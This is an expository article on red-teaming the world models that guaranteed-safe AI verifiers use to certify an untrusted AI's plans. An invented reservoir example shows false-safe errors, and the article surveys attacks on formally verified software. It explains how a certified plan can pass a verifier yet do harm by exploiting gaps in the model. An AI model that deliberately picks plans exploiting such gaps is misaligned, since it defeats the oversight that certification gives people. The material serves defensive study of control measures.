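# Red-teaming the formal world models used to certify AI actions as safe

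## How a safety certificate depends on a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems using proofs. Before an action takes effect, a program checks a proof that the action's consequences will be acceptable, and the system carries out only the actions that pass. The proof can only be about consequences in a formal model of the world, so if the model is wrong, an action may pass the check and still do harm. In computer security, red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points before an enemy exploits them or an accident exposes them. Red-teaming a world model means searching for situations in which the model wrongly predicts that a harmful action is safe.

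*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and described their common structure. A *world model* is a mathematical description of what happens after a given action. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that checks that a plan meets the specification according to the world model. It accepts a *certificate*, which is either a proof that the plan does so or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation.

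Without a world model, a verifier can only establish facts about an AI system's inputs and outputs. For example, it can establish that a control program never sends more than ten commands an hour, but it cannot determine from the program's code alone whether those commands will flood a village.

In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that selects an action in every situation, possibly at random. A world model is a function

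$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If it has several, the model leaves open which of them applies, and a proof has to hold for all of them. The specification assigns to each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the highest probability of a flood. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. The real world does not occur anywhere in this definition; the verdict depends on $\pi$ and $m$ and nothing else.

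### One plan, from proposal to verdict

Suppose an AI plans how to operate a reservoir's outlet valve for one day, in 24 hourly steps. It may move the valve up to ten times in an hour, and the water level must never pass 100. This example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The plant's engineers wrote the world model. In it, the level at the end of an hour equals the level at the start, plus the inflow, minus the water released. The release depends on the valve's position, which in the model is always exactly what the AI's last command set.

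Rain is due from hour 15 until the end of the day and will add 4 units an hour. The AI proposes to enter hour 15 with the water at 94, make eight quick adjustments to settle on the right valve opening, and then release 4 units an hour to keep the level steady. It submits the plan with a certificate, which here can be simply a list of 24 upper limits, one for the water level at the end of each hour. The verifier takes the limit for one hour, uses the model to compute the highest level that could follow an hour later, and confirms that this does not exceed the next limit. It also confirms that no limit exceeds 100. All 24 steps pass, so the verifier accepts the certificate and the valve controller carries out the plan.

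A worse plan would fail the same check. If the AI had let the water stand at 98 before the rain and released only 3 units an hour, the model would predict levels of 99, then 100, then 101, and no correct list of limits could stay within the specification. The verifier would reject the plan, and the plant would revert to the operators' standing schedule.

The model omits the fact that the real valve can stick when moved more than six times in an hour. Nobody at the plant has seen this happen, because the operators' records never exceed two movements an hour. When the accepted plan runs in reality, the valve sticks shut on the seventh adjustment, a few minutes into hour 15. The level is about 98 at the end of that hour and 102 an hour later. A *misprediction* is any case in which the model's prediction and the real outcome disagree. This one is a *false-safe error*, a misprediction in which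 a certified action violates the specification in reality.

The records cover very little of what the AI is free to do. If schedules are distinguished only by the number of movements in each hour, the rules allow $11^{24}$ of them, roughly $10^{25}$. All but about two in 100,000 contain at least one hour with more than six movements. This count treats every schedule equally, however likely the AI is to choose it. A sensible planner may rarely want to move the valve so often, but nothing in the model discourages it from doing so.

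### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

An *untrusted AI* is one whose reports nobody accepts without checking, because it may be mistaken or deceptive. The scheme lets such an AI write both the plan and the certificate. Finding a good schedule among $10^{25}$ is hard, but checking one takes 24 short calculations. If the AI writes 95 on its list where the model gives 98, the calculation for that hour fails and the plan is rejected.

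Real certificates are far longer, but checking one is still much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that the thing in one's hand is a needle. They say a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, and people have to understand only those lines, not the AI or its proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, borrows the idea of a certifying algorithm from computer science. Such an algorithm gives enough extra information with its answer for a very simple program to check the answer. A black-box AI can then search for answers without anyone having to trust it.

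*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes the same arrangement for ordinary design work. It treats AI as an untrusted generator whose output enters a project only after passing a deterministic check. In its study of a wing spar, an AI writes the program that generates the part's geometry, and an automatic gate measures the result. Passing the gate shows only that the spar meets the formal requirements within their declared scope. People decide separately whether the spar is adequate as a piece of engineering.

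That remaining question has a precise form in the reservoir. Write $T_m(\pi)$ for the set of all 24-hour histories of the water level that the model allows under plan $\pi$. The certificate establishes that every history in $T_m(\pi)$ stays at or below 100. The people living downstream want to know that the *real* level stays at or below 100. To get from the one statement to the other, it is enough to add a premise:

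> The real history under $\pi$ is one of the histories in $T_m(\pi)$.

A proof checker cannot test this premise. Its inputs are a plan, a model, a specification and a proof. They don't include what actually happens, because the check runs before the plan is carried out. A more rigorous checker, or a second one written by another team, would accept the same plan, because the proof is correct even though the premise is false. Finding the error requires comparing the model with something outside it.

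Specifications leave a similar gap. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent's important actions carry a short cryptographic proof that they comply with a formal rule. It states explicitly that such a proof does not show that the rule reflects the safety, legal or ethical requirements behind it. In the reservoir example, the rule "never above 100" is what everyone wants, and the error is entirely in the model.

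### What a person can inspect

How easily someone could find such an error depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rate the kinds from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation | No stated assumptions |
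| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, one case at a time |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote, such as published scientific ones |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that domain experts have audited in full | The whole model |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The laws and the model; a program checks the proof that connects them |
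| 5 | Nothing; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

A person can read the whole model at levels 3 and 4, and can probe it at level 2. At level 1, a person can test the model extensively but can read almost none of it. One system can mix levels. For example, a designer might hold the sensors to a stricter standard than the behaviour of the people around them. Dalrymple set levels 2 to 4 as the target for the British programme. Models learned from data have mostly not yet reached even the lower part of that range. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents learned models that can be formally analysed as a vision for the next generation of agents, though it points to early results, including models learned with a measurable abstraction error.

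The reservoir model belongs at level 3. It is short, and the engineers who wrote it have read every line. Their audit did not reveal that the model omits what happens when the valve fails, because every line is true of a working valve. Comparing the model with the records would not have revealed the omission either, since the model could match every record exactly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns in general terms that a world model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, and the reservoir model is perfectly accurate in every case anyone has checked.

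A level 4 model would do better, though probably by less than it sounds. The laws of friction imply that some valves stick, but whether this particular valve sticks depends on its wear and on the grit in its bearings, which can't be derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone and must be inferred from data. Level 5 is out of reach for the flood limit because in some possible world the rain never stops. Level 5 suits narrower properties, such as the limit of ten commands an hour, which a verifier can prove from the control program alone.

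### Modelling every relevant effect, and more

To guard against omissions, Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and to overapproximate them conservatively where feasible. An overapproximating model allows more outcomes than can really occur, which makes $T_m(\pi)$ larger. The real history is then more likely to lie inside $T_m(\pi)$, as the theorem's premise requires, but it is harder to prove that every history inside it is safe.

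A *nondeterministic model*, which gives a set of possible outcomes without probabilities, is the natural tool for this. The paper recommends it particularly for human behaviour, because a predictive model that is both accurate and readable may not be achievable there. The nondeterministic model lists what a person might do, and the proof has to cover every item on the list.

In the reservoir example, a cautious engineer might let the model's valve stick shut at any moment, however few times it has moved. Under this model, the plan that holds the water at 94 fails, as it should, but so does the same plan with a single valve movement in hour 15, which the real valve would have carried out. If the valve may stay shut from hour 15 to the end of the day, ten hours of rain bring 40 units, so the level at the start of that hour can be at most 60. To get a valid certificate, the plant must therefore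 store 34 fewer units of water. A model that allows everything makes the premise trivially true but certifies almost no useful plan, which is presumably why the requirement says "if feasible".

Even a cautious modeler has to decide which effects are relevant before overapproximating them. An engineer who lets the valve stick in the model has already thought of sticking, or at least has not assumed that the valve always responds to commands. The false-safe errors that matter most are likely to come from effects that nobody listed.

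Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model adequately. First, a model can and should represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would be evidence that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and using a world model just means writing them down. The third reply seems the strongest, and it is also a reason to red-team, since outsiders can attack a written assumption. The second is weaker than it looks, because it suggests only that somebody could have an accurate model, which does not help if the AI has it and the auditors are reading a different one.

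### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build the scheme described in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its plans have changed a good deal. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple, its first director, proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help write the world models and search for the proofs. Teams of people would audit the world models, the root of trust for the whole certification. A demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, was supposed to help create a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was viable, and so make it rational for rival developers to cooperate on pursuing it.

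In November 2025 the agency stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning work. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead broaden its toolkit for formal modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency later cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, a category that would include a reservoir controller, and turned to cybersecurity.

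Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tooling. Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and she replaces that aim with making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, and the groups the agency set out to fund include a red team. Water and wastewater operations remain on a long list of possible later domains.

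A safety proof still depends on its assumptions. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need to understand and audit those carefully. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, a faulty proof becomes a minor worry and most of the remaining risk lies in what the proof assumes. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a June 2026 letter inviting teams to apply, Ammann concedes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system, and at scale, is still hard.

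## Which prediction errors make a certificate false

A world model can be wrong about a great deal without any certified plan doing harm, so a red-teamer needs a way to tell the dangerous errors from the rest. Take a *scenario*, meaning a starting situation, a plan and the outside events that go with it. Let $\pi$ be the plan, $T_m(\pi)$ the set of histories that the model allows under it, $h$ the history that really follows, and $\mathrm{Safe}$ the set of histories that satisfy the specification. The scenario contains a false-safe error if

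$$T_m(\pi) \subseteq \mathrm{Safe} \quad \text{and} \quad h \notin \mathrm{Safe}.$$

The verifier checks the first condition but cannot check the second. When both hold, $h$ lies outside $T_m(\pi)$, so every false-safe error is a misprediction. Not every misprediction is a false-safe error, though. If $h$ lies outside $T_m(\pi)$ but inside $\mathrm{Safe}$, the model was wrong but the plan was still safe, so the error is a harmless inaccuracy. In a *false alarm*, $T_m(\pi)$ contains an unsafe history and the verifier rejects the plan, although $h$ would have been safe. The cautious reservoir model, in which the valve may stick at any moment, causes a false alarm for a plan that moves the valve only once. False alarms reduce the plant's useful storage but don't cause floods.

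*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for much the same danger. When a model serves as the safety checker, its confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

In the reservoir example, whether a prediction error makes the certificate false depends on the error's direction and the margin the plan leaves, not on the error's size alone. The plan that holds the water at 94 uses a single valve movement, so sticking plays no part, and it leaves a margin of 6 units below the certified limit of 100. The model assumes 4 units of rain an hour for ten hours. If 4.5 units an hour fall instead, the level rises by half a unit an hour and ends the day at 99, so the limit holds even though the model is wrong about every hour. If 4.7 units an hour fall, the level ends at 101, which is a false-safe error. If only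 2 units an hour fall, the model's error is much larger than in either of these cases, but the level ends at 74, well below the limit.

### How much agreement a proof needs

The premise from the previous section, that the real history is one of the histories in $T_m(\pi)$, is enough to carry a proof over to reality. For a flood limit it is more than enough. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, define a weaker relation called *reachset conformance*. Write $S_r$ for the real system, $S_a$ for the abstract model, and $\mathrm{Reach}_t(S,u)$ for the set of outputs that a system $S$ can produce at time $t$ under the input $u$. The model is reachset-conformant if

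$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(S_r,u) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}_t(S_a,u) \quad \text{for every input } u \text{ and every time } t.$$

If the model's possible outputs include every output the system can produce, and none of the model's outputs is unsafe, then none of the system's outputs is unsafe either. A safety property proved on the model therefore also holds for the system.

This can work even when the model contains none of the real system's histories. In an example by Roehm and colleagues, the real output swings between −0.5 and 0.5, while every history that the model allows stays constant at some value between −1 and 1. A proof on this model that the output never exceeds 1 still holds for the real system. But a proof that the output never changes would be false for the real system, because reachset conformance compares only the possible outputs at each moment, not how one moment leads to the next.

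The conformance relation to require therefore depends on the specification. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, order three relations from weakest to strongest. Reachset conformance supports limits on what the output may be at a given time. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce every real sequence of outputs, which is the premise from the previous section. It also supports properties that link outputs at different times, such as a limit on how fast the water may rise. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states as well, so it also supports properties of quantities that are not outputs. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys other relations and offers guidance on choosing one.

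*Sound abstraction*, the standard that level 4 world models have to meet, is a condition on single steps. From a real state, one can either let the world run for a step and translate the result into the model's terms, or translate the state first and then run the model for a step. Dalrymple and colleagues call the abstraction sound if the second route allows every result that the first can produce. Because the condition covers every state, a proof can apply it repeatedly along a whole history.

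According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. "Necessary" here must mean necessary for transferring all such properties. If the real system can reach even one output outside the model's reachable set, a property that forbids only that output could be proved on the model but would be false of the system. Transferring a single fixed limit does not require full conformance. For example, the reservoir that ends the day at 99 when the model predicts 94 breaks conformance but stays within the limit. A red-teamer who finds a break in conformance therefore has a lead, but still needs to find a certified plan in which it causes a violation.

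### What refutes a model

A single observation can refute a nondeterministic model if the comparison allows for measurement error. Roehm and colleagues define a valid counterexample as an input, a time, a set that encloses every output the model can reach at that time, and a measured output with a known error bound. The measurement refutes the model if every value within the error bound lies outside the set. The enclosing set may be larger than the exact one, which is often too hard to compute. Using a larger set makes some real errors undetectable but never produces a spurious counterexample.

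In the reservoir's original accident, the valve sticks early in hour 15. Suppose the gauge is accurate to within 1 unit and reads 98 at the end of that hour. The true level is then between 97 and 99, but the model allows only 94, so the reading refutes the model about half an hour before the water passes 100. A red-teamer can therefore expose the error without causing a flood. A reading of 94.6 would not have shown whether the model was wrong, because the true level could have been 94. Readings that agree with the model cannot establish conformance, however many there are, because they cover finitely many cases and conformance is defined over all cases.

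Probabilistic models are harder to refute. Suppose the engineers now model the valve as sticking with probability 1 in 2,500 in any hour, and the specification allows a flood probability of at most 1 per cent a day. Over 24 hours the valve sticks with a probability of just under 1 per cent, so the verifier accepts the plan with eight quick adjustments. A flood would not contradict the model, which gave it a small but positive probability. The false-safe error here is that the *real* daily probability of a flood under the plan exceeds the certified 1 per cent, and a single day can't show that.

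A statistical test can give grounds for rejecting a model in which the valve has a 1 in 2,500 chance of sticking when it is moved eight times within an hour on a dry day with the water low. The operators make these movements on five such days, having decided beforehand to reject the model if the valve sticks on at least two of them. If the model is right, the chance of this is about 1 in 600,000 (ten possible pairs of days, times the square of 1 in 2,500). The operators have to decide beforehand because a red team that tried 2,500 such scenarios and reported only those in which the valve stuck would have something to report 63 per cent of the time, even if the model were perfect.

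When there are many different scenarios, a common way to score a model is to average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual outcome. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses this score and shows that it is the sum of the world's randomness and the model's divergence from the world. Even a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.69 per toss, so a poor score alone does not refute a model, though a rival model that scores clearly better on fresh data is good evidence against it. The general world models of guaranteed-safe AI, which give a *set* of probability distributions, are even harder to refute, because the evidence has to rule out every distribution in the set.

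### Four measures of fidelity

A model either conforms or it doesn't. Dann and colleagues, who study simulators in which an AI learns to act, compare four ways to measure *how close* a model is to reality. Two of them use a policy's *value*, which is its expected total reward. For the reservoir, let the value be the probability of getting through the day without a flood. The last column of the table shows the result of each measure for the original model, in which the valve never sticks.

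| What has to be close | Requirement | Reservoir model |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Under every policy, the model and reality give similar probabilities to whole histories up to some horizon | Fails for plans with busy hours |
| Single steps | In every relevant state and for every relevant action, they give similar probabilities to the next state | Holds up to six movements an hour, fails above that |
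| Policy values | Every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in reality | Fails for plans that make the valve stick in the rain |
| Optimal value | The best achievable value is nearly the same in both | Holds exactly |

If a model's trajectories are close to the real ones under all policies, then its single-step predictions are close wherever those policies lead, which in turn means its policy values are close. If every policy's value is nearly right, so is the best policy's value. The only reverse implication that holds in general is that if a model gets every single step right, in all states and for all actions, it also gets trajectories right. Matching the trajectories of one particular policy is a much weaker condition, because that policy may rarely or never visit the states where the model is wrong.

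The optimal value is too weak a measure because it concerns only the best policy. In the reservoir, a plan with one valve movement is certain to avoid a flood both in the model and in reality, so the two optimal values are equal. The plan with eight adjustments also gets a perfect score in the model, but in reality it causes a flood. As Dann and colleagues point out, two models can share an optimal value even if no near-optimal policy in one is near-optimal in the other.

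They favour accurate policy values as the goal, and they illustrate the advantage with a television that shows static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts trajectories badly, because it is wrong about most of what a camera would record. But its *value gap*, the difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality, is zero for every policy. In practice they recommend a compromise, which is to train on single steps with extra weight on the states that matter to the policies of interest, and they search for the policy with the largest gap.

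The reservoir's engineers would have gone wrong in choosing the weights. The model's single-step error averages zero over the operators' records, because they contain no hour with more than two movements, but it does not average zero over the hours in the AI's plan. The engineers could also go wrong in choosing the reward. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes information that suffices for a task from information that suffices for safety. Two situations may have the same reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. If the reward counted only the water delivered, a model could match every policy's value and still predict floods wrongly. Policy-value closeness guards against false-safe errors only if the value includes the safety specification.

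### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause is a **wrong parameter**. In one experiment by Lützow and colleagues, a simulated pendulum is 5 per cent longer than the model assumes, so each small swing takes about 2.5 per cent longer. The difference is hardly visible at first, but after 20 swings the pendulum is on the opposite side from where the model predicts. The rain of 4.7 units an hour is the same kind of error.

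A **missing variable** can look like a wrong parameter whose best value changes from test to test. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested a car brake whose friction depends on its temperature, how it was run in, and whether the disc is wet or corroded. Their model had no variables for these conditions. They first fitted it to each test separately, then fitted a single version to six tests at once. The joint version's mean squared error for brake pressure was roughly 8 to 16 times that of the separate fits. Adding uncertainty to the model solved much of the problem without adding the variables. A version calibrated on the same six tests to predict a range of outcomes also enclosed the results of two tests not used in calibration.

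The sticking valve is a **missing mechanism**, because the model includes the commands but not how too many of them jam the valve. Here too, a wider range can protect against something nobody thought of. A valve stuck shut affects the water level just as 4 extra units of inflow an hour would, so an engineer who had allowed for an inflow of up to 8 units would have covered sticking by accident. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* describes a way to adapt a model until it conforms to measurements, and demonstrates it on a real autonomous vehicle. This works only if the model's uncertain terms can account for the deviation. Lützow and colleagues describe a pendulum model whose equation for the angle contains no uncertain term. Once a measured pair of states violates that equation, no amount of uncertainty elsewhere can make the model reproduce the pair.

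A model that is accurate where its makers tested it can still be wrong in **use outside its domain**. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a hypothetical delivery robot trained mainly in one warehouse corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe, and meets forklift traffic that was never in its data. The brake tests are similarly limited. All eight used the same sequence of pressures, and the statistical guarantee covers only cases like the recorded ones. If a supplier changes a component, the guarantee no longer applies until new measurements are taken.

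Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the domain limits of physics-based models into the specification. The reservoir's engineers could likewise add the rule "no more than two valve movements an hour", because their records don't cover more frequent movements. The verifier would then reject the dangerous plan even though nobody at the plant knew that the valve could stick. It would also raise false alarms about plans with three to six movements an hour, which the real valve can handle.

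A **wrong mapping from sensors to model states** makes the calculation start from the wrong state, even if the equations are perfect. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and so predicts a clear path. In the reservoir, suppose the gauge has slipped and reads 7 units too low. The AI holds the water at what it takes to be 94, but the real level is 101 all day. Every reading agrees with the prediction, so testing the model against this gauge would not reveal the error. Lützow and colleagues note that when measurements are noisy, their guarantees apply to the measured quantities, not to the true states.

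Finally, **people may change their behaviour in response** to the system. A car may have driven a million miles safely, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this record may stop being a guide if other drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them. Upstream of the reservoir, farmers might notice that the AI always copes with rain and begin draining their flooded fields into the river. The engineers' data, though accurate when collected, would then be out of date because of the system's own success. One extra unit an hour would take the water from 94 to 104 by the end of the day.

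### What a search over the model's variables can reach

A red-teamer working entirely inside the model can vary its starting level, inflow, commands and constants. This helps against wrong parameters, because it would show that the plan fails once the rain exceeds 4.6 units an hour, and the engineers would then know what to measure carefully. But no setting of these variables represents a jammed valve, a slipped gauge or a variable that the model lacks, and none represents the farmers' reaction as a consequence of the AI's conduct. More computing power doesn't change this. Testing inside the model can catch some uses outside its domain, such as eight valve movements, which the model can represent. It may miss others, such as a forklift that the robot's model has no way to represent.

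Running the same scenarios on the real system can reveal some of the hidden causes. Whether the valve sticks depends only on the commands, which the model does contain. Nearly every possible schedule includes an hour with more than six movements, so running a randomly chosen schedule for one day, with the reservoir nearly empty, would almost certainly test whether the valve sticks. The brake is harder to test, because a tester could try every sequence of pressures on a cool, dry disc and learn nothing about a wet one. The tester has to think of varying the conditions, or test for long enough that they vary on their own. Catching the slipped gauge requires measuring the water in another way. The farmers' response can't appear in a test that ends before they have had time to notice the AI.

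## What attacks on formally verified systems have found

People have attacked *formally verified* software for about fifteen years, and their results suggest where a red-teamer should look. Such software has a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. The *trusted computing base* is everything the proof relies on but doesn't verify, usually including the operating system and the hardware. If part of that base behaves differently from what the proof assumes, the program can fail even though the proof is correct, as the reservoir plan did.

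### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must stay in agreement even when machines crash and the network loses messages. The procedures for reaching agreement, called protocols, are easy to get wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with correctness proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The IronFleet and Verdi proofs were meant to show that the servers together behave like a single server. Chapar's were meant to show a weaker property, roughly that nobody sees an effect without also being able to see its cause. All the proofs assumed that a thin layer of ordinary code, the *shim layer*, correctly connects the proved program to the network and the disk.

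The team read the code and documentation, identified each system's assumptions, and tried to make them fail. It built a fuzzer, a program that subjects software to unusual conditions. The fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false operating-system errors. The team also checked each system for bugs known from the other two and from unverified systems. It found 16 bugs in all.

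| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi took part of a client's request for the whole and crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The faulty components typically ran to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. The specification and tool bugs could let a wrong program pass verification, although none of the bugs was an error of reasoning in a proof. The team demonstrated this in IronFleet by changing seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still verified. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. The build tool had a worse flaw, since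 it would approve any program when the prover crashed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

One of the eleven shim-layer bugs doesn't fit that category well, because it occurred in a function that came straight from verified code. The function ran out of memory and crashed Verdi when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered what the function computes but didn't account for memory running out, much as the reservoir model leaves out the possibility of a valve jamming.

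The team spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so the zero in the table is evidence that the verified systems have few or none. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems, 12 were in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger products with many users. Their explanation for the zero is that a proved component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake in the specification or verifier happens to hide it, whereas one mistake is enough to cause a bug in the shim layer.

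The team then built a toolkit that tests the shim layer by linking it to small test programs in place of the verified code. The toolkit also checks the specification and the verifier. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but this is little evidence of how many new bugs it would find, because the team designed it around those 16.

The same approach would suit the reservoir. Its model assumes that the valve is always where the last command put it, and a tester can check this at the valve, without the planner or the verifier and with very little water. The AI can choose among $11^{24}$ daily schedules, but the valve moves between 0 and 10 times in any hour, so eleven one-hour tests cover every possible number of movements. The tests with seven or more movements could jam the valve. Eleven tests are enough only if what happens in one hour doesn't depend on the hour before. If it did, the tester would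 have to try $11 \times 11 = 121$ pairs of hours, which would take up to 242 hours.

### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates programs from a programming language into processor instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original specifies. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a generator of random C programs.

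Csmith generates only programs that have one correct result under the C standard. The testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If one result differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably at fault. This method would miss a mistake shared by all the compilers, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler it tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

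In CompCert, six such errors were in the front end, which reads the source program and had no proof at that time. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler had produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and cannot hold anything below −32,768, a limit the model had left out. No wrong program resulted, because the next tool rejected the instruction, as CompCert's designers had assumed it would.

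Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler, which rearranges programs to make them faster. It found errors there in every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert, where that part is proved correct. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong code. The search had taken about six years of processor time, too long for bad luck to explain the result.

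 After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

### A Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the two exchange messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. The handshake had a security proof and had resisted attack for 14 years when Vanhoef and Piessens broke its protection in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* in 2017. The proof established that the key stays private and that each side is who it claims to be, and both remained true during the attack. But the proof did not model *when* a device should install the key, as the two researchers explained in a briefing for the Black Hat security conference.

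*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented a formal model detailed enough to detect the weakness, but only after the weakness had been discovered. The standard runs to more than three thousand pages, so any model of it has to leave things out, and nothing in the earlier proof showed that this omission mattered.

### Vehicles that withstood a red team

The US defence research agency DARPA set up its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), professional attackers first spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could, for instance, take control of a small quadcopter in flight.

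Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it never reads or writes the wrong part of memory, drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The last theorem covers only messages that arrive, so jamming the radio link would not contradict it. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the vehicle. After another six weeks with full access to the code, the red team could not break in.

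In the next phase, the engineers gave the attackers administrator control of the compartment that ran the camera software on the vehicle's computer. A verified operating-system kernel, seL4, separated this compartment from the rest of the system. The attackers destroyed the camera software in mid-flight but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is also very positive, but it lists vulnerabilities that remained at the end. The team had made an aircraft cross its geofence, a virtual boundary it was supposed to stay within. It had also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its deceleration poorly. Draper classes both as weaknesses of specification. The braking failure looks very much like a false-safe error, since a vehicle that stops less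 sharply than its model predicts needs more room than its software allows. Other weaknesses lay in communications, much of which the programme had excluded from its scope, and in users who believed their tools guaranteed more than they did.

The team's search method may also be useful for world models. The attackers read the design, built a reference model of the system, and searched first where they guessed its designers had run short of time or made concessions.

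### New attacks, some with AI

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries advertised as formally verified. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. A later count by his company, Symbolic Software, in *The Verification Facade* (2026), lists sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. An unsound axiom is an assumption that can make a false theorem provable. If Kobeissi is right, some of these proofs were themselves defective, unlike those for CompCert or the Wi-Fi handshake.

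The developers, Cryspen, disagree, and claim in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes and disputes this claim. In the same reply, Cryspen acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL*, an older verified library with 135,000 lines of generated C. The two sides seem to disagree partly about which code counts as verified. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) adds that the proofs concern a translation of the program into another language, and that the translation can distort features that matter for security. Such a proof is about a model of the program, which someone has to check against the original.

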